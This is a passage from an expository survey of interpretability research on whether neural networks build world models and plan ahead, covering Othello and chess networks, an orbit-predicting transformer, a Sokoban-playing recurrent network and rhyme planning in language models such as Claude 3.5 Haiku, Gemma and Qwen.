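The Othello network trained on random games passed every test, while the one trained on championship games almost never treated two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. Part of the gap could come from the 1% threshold, because a network trained on expert play may give a legal but foolish move less than 1% probability. But the championship network also failed the detour test, which doesn't use that threshold. It was trained on a far narrower range of positions and on much less data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

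The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks and had them play against programs that made only legal moves, some chosen to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 networks could be provoked into an illegal move. But against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained in the usual way on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. One possible reason is that the second network won sooner and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

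Balogh and Jelasity also report that in most of their networks, the board state that a probe could read had no causal role in the choice of move. Their probes read only the last layer, where a network may already have finished using the board state, so this doesn't rule out that a representation of the board in an earlier layer affects the move.

Large language models can fail in the same way. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 clues about the seating of three people. It solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other, and its compression score was only 0.21.

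### Does the model carry over to new tasks?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way when its examples are compatible with several. For Othello, the test works as follows:

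1. The researchers give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train the network a little further on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. They record the labels it predicts for other lists of moves.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the network generalises in terms of boards, it should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore didn't make the network any better at using the board for a new task, and made it more likely to confuse different boards.

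The networks were more likely to treat two different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, which are about all that next-move prediction requires it to get right.

This result is compatible with the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves without relying on that board when learning a different task from 100 examples. The test was also narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another, and it used different networks from the ones edited in earlier research.

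### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

In the 2025 paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts planetary orbits would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them well. Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to many other problems.

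They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

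In a larger version, they used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits numerical data, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law when a simpler model received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the task was feasible.

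The strange formulas shouldn't be taken too literally. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, it will fit their errors. But the experiment does show that learning to predict orbits almost perfectly gave the network little help in learning about force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) that the failure came from how the earlier network was set up, and they changed three things.

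The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing at the start of training indicated that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that the network had only partly learned this. The best linear map from its token vectors to real coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances, let alone forces. Using fewer tokens or representing coordinates as ordinary numbers solves this.

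Vafa and colleagues had found that representing positions as ordinary numbers worked less well than using tokens. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up from step to step until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the network much more robust, and ordinary numbers then worked better than tokens.

*Memory.* Even with both fixes, a network given 100 past positions mainly represented the shape of the orbit. A probe recovered the ellipse's dimensions with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When the network was given only the latest two positions, the probe recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse's dimensions with about 0.9.

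Liu and colleagues therefore showed that poor coordinates probably contributed to the earlier failure, which wasn't a general limit of transformers. They also showed that the network that predicts most accurately isn't necessarily one that has learned Newton's law. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately because it fitted an ellipse to many points, which is less sensitive to noise. A network can therefore fail a test for one world model because it has learned another that suits its task better.

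Their evidence for a "Newtonian" network is weaker than the term suggests. It consists of linear probes, and they didn't alter the force inside the network to see whether the orbit would bend accordingly, or repeat the earlier test of learning a new task. The short memory may also have made a force-like quantity hard to avoid. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2,$$

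where $\vec a$ is the planet's acceleration, which is its force divided by its mass. The first two terms just continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that predicts well from two positions must add something close to the last term, so a probe might find the force there even if the network had learned nothing more general about gravity. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, that may be too close to the output to count as an interesting world model.

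### Does an editable board deserve the name?

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, argue that "world model" is too strong a term for a decoded board because it "lacks the generative mechanism underlying the token sequences". They would reserve the term for a causal model of how each move makes later ones possible.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell requires a world model to be causal, abstract and easy to use for the tasks at hand. The first Othello-GPT results did not impress her, but she changed her mind about the network's representation of the board after the linear-probe results appeared and she and her colleagues tried and failed to disprove them. She accepts that this representation is causal and relevant. But she doubts that it is abstract if the network computes it with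 a large collection of local rules, because those rules couldn't easily be adapted to a 10 × 10 board.

Whether to call an internal state a "world model" matters less if the speaker says which claim the evidence supports. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg want a definition that experiments can test, and their conditions provide one for internal states. The term becomes misleading when someone shows that a network has such a state and then uses the term to suggest that the network has also learned rules, can transfer what it learned, or understands.

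A system can use a world model without being able to build a new one. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) discusses the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who took Othello-GPT as evidence that language models understand the world to some extent. Wu grants that the network has a meaningful board and uses it, then asks what else follows. Imagine two systems that have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, so they answer every question about the map identically. Both then receive reports that fully describe the connections between places in a new environment. One draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the original map could have revealed this difference. Similarly, the board edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board to predict moves, but not that it could work out the rules of another game from examples.

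Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even correct states and rules can leave out what matters for understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Given the number 641, one domino never falls. Someone who tracks every domino can explain that its neighbours never fell either, but the useful explanation is that 641 is prime. A defender of the world-model account could reply that a richer model would include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can contain anything, no failure of understanding could count against the account. They claim only that having a world model isn't the same as understanding, not that AI systems can't understand.

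The philosopher David Freeborn takes a more generous view in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). He argues that understanding comes in degrees, and that a system has some of it if an internal model tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" into pieces that work locally and don't combine into a few general principles. That description fits the taxi networks well. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that a world model has significance only through the people who interpret and use it. If that is right, editing a network's internal state or testing it on detours or orbits could not show that it understands anything, because the significance of its world model would depend on people outside the network.

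## Do game-playing networks look ahead?

Othello-GPT's internal board describes the position as it stands. To play chess well, people also work out what could happen a few moves later, and a network that plays well might do the same. Suppose that White can win by moving a knight to g6, because Black must take it with a pawn and White can then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network could find the knight move in three ways:

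- *Heuristics*: it has learned that giving up a knight tends to work when the pieces are arranged like this.
- *Look-ahead*: it works out that the rook can give checkmate after the capture, and uses this to choose the knight move.
- *Search*: it follows other first moves in the same way, and chooses the one that leads to the best result.

The network plays the same move whichever story is true, but the stories predict different activations. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook's later move, and damaging that information should make the knight move less likely. If it searches, damaging information about an alternative line of play should also affect which line it chooses.

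### A chess network that answers in one pass

Most of the evidence on chess comes from the engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela. The full engine combines a neural network with an external search program, which explores many possible continuations and uses the network to decide which ones to focus on. The part of the network that suggests moves, called the policy network, takes one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. Researchers study the policy network without the external search, so any looking ahead has to happen inside those layers.

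In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note that a policy network slightly smaller than the one they studied reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess without any search. That rating is far above those of most amateurs but below those of the best human players. The network they studied learned from searches that an earlier version of Leela had run, so its training rewarded it for predicting which moves a search would favour, whether it did so by looking ahead or by recognising patterns.

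The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store later moves at the squares those moves involve, and they used this guess to choose where to intervene.

### Finding the third move inside the network

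Each player's turn counts as one move, so in the example the knight move is first, Black's capture is second and the rook's checkmate is third.

The researchers needed positions that simple rules of thumb couldn't solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. As a stand-in for rules of thumb, they used a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the first player's moves in the best line a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

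The weak network also helped them choose inputs for activation patching. For each puzzle, they made many altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept alterations that brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but changed the weak network's output little. The original and altered positions therefore differed in a detail that affected Leela's answer but that simpler rules tended to miss.

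They then copied the activation at one square and one layer from the altered run into the original run, and repeated this for every square and layer. They measured how far each copy reduced the log odds of the winning move,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the move's probability. In early layers, the square they had altered mattered most, as it must, because nothing else in the input had changed. In late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most. But in the middle layers, the landing square of the *third* move had an unusually large effect. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

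If the network uses the third move to choose the first, information has to travel between their squares. When the researchers patched the outputs of the attention heads, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than any other. An attention head gives each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that controls how much information passes between them. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one for information passing from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

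Jenner and colleagues set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect. In most puzzles, however, this link was not critical.

Another experiment tested whether the network computes the consequences of the third move. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads should help determine what a rook there would attack. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook would come from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of the puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, this kind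 of blocking lowered the log odds of the winning first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This test is more specific than the patching because the look-ahead story predicts which heads should matter, based on the type of piece that makes the third move.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square, given where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. A random copy is a weak baseline, but the choice of puzzles makes a trivial explanation less likely, since the weak network had given the third move a probability of 10% or less even when given the position immediately before it.

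These effects were strongest in puzzles like the example, where the opponent captures on the square the first player has just moved to. These puzzles, which often involve sacrifices, made up 83% of the filtered set and 47% of the original one. In other puzzles the effects were generally weaker, and the special link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues don't know why the opponent's move has so little effect, although the reply may have been too obvious to matter.

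They also acknowledge that they can't describe the algorithm that produces the look-ahead, that they studied a single line of play and so did not test for search, and that they deliberately chose unusually complex positions. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

Learned heuristics could still explain these results. A detailed learned pattern for "sacrifice on g6, then rook to h4" would also have to use information from h4, so patching that square would disrupt it. The experiments mostly damaged information about the later move. A stronger test would replace that information with information about a *different* later move and check whether the network then chose the first move that leads to it.

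### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' turns, so the seventh move is the first player's fourth. Cruz also sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the network handles these types differently. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types and almost none in others. The head L12H12 sometimes carried information directly from the fifth move to the first. It was more important in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't.

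The evidence is much weaker by the seventh move. A probe located that move's landing square only slightly better than a probe on a random network did, and patching the square had a small effect. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the network's limit, so "seven moves ahead" is an upper bound rather than a typical depth.

Cruz also looked for puzzles in which the network splits its probability between two good first moves, each with its own clear continuation. Only 609 of more than four million puzzles met all the conditions. In many of them, patching the third move's square in one line made the first move of the other line more likely. This is causal evidence that the network follows more than one line.

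| Finding | Method | Is it causal? |
|---|---|---|
| The third move's square affects the choice of first move | Patching and ablation | Yes |
| The fifth move's square affects it | Patching and ablation | Yes, in some types of puzzle |
| The seventh move's square affects it | Patching and ablation | Yes, but the effect is small |
| The network holds the opponent's later moves | Probing | No; patching found no significant direct effect |
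| A later move in one line affects the odds of a rival first move | Patching | Yes, in a small and highly selected set |

*Evidence on Leela from Jenner and colleagues and Cruz.*

The result on rival lines is weaker evidence for search than it may appear. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 100%, so anything that makes one of two favourites less likely will tend to make the other more likely. The network could follow both lines separately and compare them only when it produces its final scores.

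A newer Leela network does seem to work largely this way. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke its computation into features, many of which have recognisable meanings such as "a square the enemy rook defends". They identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top-rated moves. On average, only about 7% of the features in the two lists combined appeared in both. In positions where the network rated one move clearly higher, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, and later features for the other move by 1.8%.

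That looks like several evaluations running in parallel. A conventional search program also uses what it finds in one line to decide which to examine next, and none of these experiments shows Leela's policy network doing so. Cruz also concedes that the results can't be used to tell whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

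Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so their results couldn't show what happens to the look-ahead when Leela gets a puzzle wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined some of those failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised). They adapted the logit lens to the same network to read its preferred move at each layer.

The top-ranked moves change a great deal from layer to layer. In one puzzle, early layers ranked captures highly, later ones ranked checks highly, and only the final output ranked the winning knight sacrifice first. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of about 1,000 in the middle layers to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the last. But in many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same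 difficulty filters as the earlier study, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

To check whether a middle layer had put the right move first by luck, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's landing square again had an outsized influence in the middle to late layers. A probe located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the single link in L12H12 weakened the correct move more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

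They also tested whether this link helped to put the correct move first. They used the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the correct intermediate answers, though the network often had other support for them.

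In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, where the network abandoned the correct move, the solution involved a sacrifice. Most of the correct first moves were checks or captures, but in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

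Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. They measured safety with scoring rules from an older version of the conventional chess engine Stockfish, and found that late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then used positions from ordinary games to find a direction in the activations that strengthens the tendency to reduce threats, and steered the network the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions was much less effective.

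This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the 71.7% figure doesn't measure how often that preference caused them. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzle solutions are often bold moves, and making the network bolder would help with many puzzles for a variety of possible reasons. The paper also states that it can't describe how the network implements the preference.

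Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in their newer network, in a position where White's queen can give checkmate immediately. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a feature that detects one of White's own pawns, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. Taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect. They traced the low probability to the network's emphasis on defence, though this evidence comes from a single position.

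Leela's policy network probably learned a preference that serves it well in ordinary games and applied it in these puzzles, where it does harm. The last layer is still very useful overall, as the jump in playing strength shows. The training target could also be at fault, because the network learned to predict the results of a search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), on chess networks that play without search, uses the overridden moves to illustrate how imitating a search differs from playing well without one, though it notes that the evidence comes from a smaller network than the one it trains. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the original training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average, so training would have rewarded the network for playing these solutions if the positions had come up.

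The claim that Leela looks ahead can therefore be true and still lead to a wrong prediction about what it will play. In these puzzles, the look-ahead mechanism finds the winning move and raises its probability, but another part of the network outweighs it. So a wrong answer doesn't show that the network lacks the mechanism. To predict behaviour from a functional story, we also need to know what else influences the output and which influence is strongest.

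### A plan that researchers can read in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make a level impossible. DRC, the network that researchers have studied most in this game, learned to play by trial and error from rewards alone, without a built-in simulator for trying out moves.

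DRC has three layers, which it runs three times before each step. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. DRC is recurrent, meaning it carries these grids from one step to the next and can keep improving what it has already worked out. It solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps at the start, which suggests planning but doesn't show what happens inside the network.

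Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out three requirements for planning. The network must form sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the sequences must influence what it does. They looked for a plan that records, for every square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either entry could instead be "never".

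Small linear probes predicted both facts from the network's activations far better than similar probes could from the board itself. Each probe used only the activations at one square, and adding the surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. During the first few steps, these routes often grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Sometimes a route leads to a dead end, and the network replaces it with a longer one that works.

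Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the direction for the long route's first step or push to one other square. If the network follows its internal plan, it should take the long route and still solve the level.

| Layer edited | Player's route: plan edit | Player's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
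|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*How often the network solved the level by the long route, in 200 levels of each kind.*

Random edits sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely between sets of random directions, so just disturbing the short route may be enough in some levels. But the plan edits were much more reliable. They marked only the beginning of the long route, and the network had to complete the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the internal plan also changed to follow the new route.

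This account fits what happened early in training, when the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans well. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

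### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the plan without probes, because many of the network's channels stand for a direction of movement. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there. Some of these path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the network can store the second push until it has finished the first.

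The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels changed the network's next action to a chosen alternative 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the player's movement, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

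Because the plan is visible in single channels, the researchers could study the weights that build it. Suppose that a box stands several squares to the left of a target with nothing in between. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets start a short "box right" path at each end.
2. Other weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy this activity to neighbouring squares. One set extends the path to the right from the box, and another extends it to the left from the target. Further sets let a path turn a corner.
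3. Walls produce negative activity. The same extension weights spread it back along the path, which erases a route that has hit a wall and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes would send the box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

These weights encode where a push in each direction will move a box, which is part of a model of the game. The network also keeps alternative routes active and selects among them, which is much closer to search than anything anyone has demonstrated in Leela's policy network.

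Several interventions tested individual steps. In one level, the researchers changed the negative activity at a wall to positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same kind of edit stopped the network from erasing a path in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term channels. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activity has other uses in those channels. In another level, the researchers removed the weights through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

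The account also led to the less obvious prediction that the network doesn't compare the lengths of two routes, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. If paths grow one square at a time and the network follows the first strong connection, it should usually choose the shorter route only because that route is complete sooner. The researchers gave the network a head start on two routes, of 13 and 7 steps, so that each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer one. When they left three squares to fill on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the shorter.

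They also used the account to repair a failure. The network trained on small boards. On much larger ones, the activity in its path channels fades before the two ends of a route can meet. In one family of zigzag levels, the network failed on every board larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 × 25. Larger increases could make the activity chaotic.

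Taufeeque and colleagues also describe DRC as a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation, which is a bigger claim than their account of how it builds routes. They argue that a path's strength acts as the network's estimate of how good the path is, but admit that this strength doesn't measure the path's length, which the reward penalises. Whether evaluating paths this way counts as pursuing a goal depends partly on the definition, but the account of the path channels doesn't depend on the answer.

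### Why the Sokoban evidence goes further

In the main chess experiments, researchers mostly showed that damaging information about a later move makes the winning first move less likely. In Sokoban, researchers wrote a different plan into the network, which then carried it out. They also traced how the weights extend, erase and select routes. This account correctly predicted a choice that would be surprising if the network simply preferred shorter routes. Four more separately trained networks had similar path channels and extension weights, and most also showed clear suppression between directions.

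Taufeeque and colleagues' account is incomplete. They couldn't interpret 21 of the network's 96 channels. They don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. They also don't know whether a network with a different design would learn the same method.

DRC was also easier to explain than Leela. Its grids line up with the board, and most of its connections reach only neighbouring squares, so a plan usually has to spread across the board in small steps that researchers can watch. Leela's attention heads can connect any two squares in a single step, and chess has an opponent whose replies the network must allow for. A language model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line would be harder still to study, because text has no board that researchers can use to locate the plan.

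## Do language models choose a rhyme before writing the line?

The line break is the natural place to look for a plan in a poem, and a language model processes it as a token like any other. If the model has already chosen its next rhyme by then, the activations at that token may contain the word.

There are two stories about how a model completes a rhyming couplet:

- *Improvisation*: it writes the second line word by word and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end.
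- *Planning*: it picks a rhyme word first and writes a line that leads to it.

Suppose the planned word is "rabbit", and a researcher replaces it with "green" at the line break. If the model plans, the line should end in "green", and the earlier words should change to suit it. If the model improvises, the swap should make little difference to the rhyme, because the model finds a rhyme for the first line only when it reaches the end of the second. Editing the last word of the first line is less informative, because it changes the sound the second line has to match, so the rhyme should change under either story.

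*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In *forward planning*, the model represents a later word early on, and this representation causes it to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. Forward planning can happen without backward planning. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

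### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

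"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how the model came to end the second line with "rabbit". It used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. Some of the most important features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "it" at the end of the first line activated features for matching sounds, which then activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

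The trace describes the imitation, so the researchers also edited Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it wrote a line ending in "habit". They also tried suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature from another poem at each token position in turn. This edit affected the final word only when made at the line break.

The best evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like". Tracing it in the same way showed that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the "rabbit" features were suppressed, the model switched to wording that suited "habit".

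In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. With "green" injected, for example, a couplet about a bot named Claude included the line "who tried to be helpful and green". These results show that Haiku can write towards an injected word, but they don't measure how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed such features in the rest, or the model may sometimes improvise. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and as a biased sample.

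In May 2026, Anthropic reported using a newer method, which turns activations into written descriptions, to identify "rabbit" as the planned ending in Claude Opus 4.6 before the model wrote it. Researchers outside the company can't inspect either model, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models.

### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

An early test on an open model suggested that it improvised its rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features early in the line that represented "habit" and whose suppression both removed that word and changed the words leading up to it. Features promoting "habit" began to matter only at the last word.

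The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one program, it wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by each item's second element, which the code would call "1". When the researchers suppressed features for the upcoming "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. Whether a model plans may therefore depend on the task.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model at a single token, using the difference between its average activations on lines with two different rhyme sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, and most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one. But a model that chose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line would also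 respond to this edit, because it would still need the rhyme sound from the first line.

Their test of the words in between is more informative. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit the rhyme, it should often produce the rhyme again without the first line. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one couplet, Gemma 2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Those lines diverge several words before the rhyme, but the test doesn't generally show how early a model chooses the rhyme, because a model that settled on "light" just before writing "golden" would also pass.

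Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for its rhyme sound and boosted features for another couplet's rhyme sound. In the larger models, up to about 40% of second lines then ended in the new rhyme. Without the edit, about 60% rhymed correctly. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

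The test for backward planning used second lines written with and without steering, with the last word removed from each. The steered model then completed both kinds of line. If the steered lines had been written to prepare for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing them. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both, although results for the larger models leaned slightly toward the steered lines, as planning would predict.

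Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, and their conclusion may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words between it and the rhyme could indicate which rhyme was coming. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, so those words had to add to an effect that the steering already produced. The first test could therefore detect weak preparation that the second would miss.

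Hanna and Ameisen's account of how Qwen-3 rhymes also resembles improvisation. The model starts the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause it to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

Over shorter distances, Qwen-3 does plan. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model needs to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, and removing its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Boosting such features fivefold also helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on examples they had got wrong. In a few couplets, the largest model's features for a coming word, such as "night", became active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers used features like these to steer ordinary stories, larger models were better at writing a whole phrase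 that led to the word.

### Is the plan at the line break?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the rhyme at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the first word of the second line. As with BERT's phrase boundaries, however, the probe's success didn't mean that the model used the information.

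To test that, they used pairs of prompts that differed only in the first line's last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at the line break from one prompt into the other, at all layers, and checked whether the second line switched to the other rhyme. It switched 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 0–7% of the time in the other 13 models. When they instead copied the activations at the first line's last word, the rhyme switched in 37–90% of lines in every model except the two smallest Qwen3 models.

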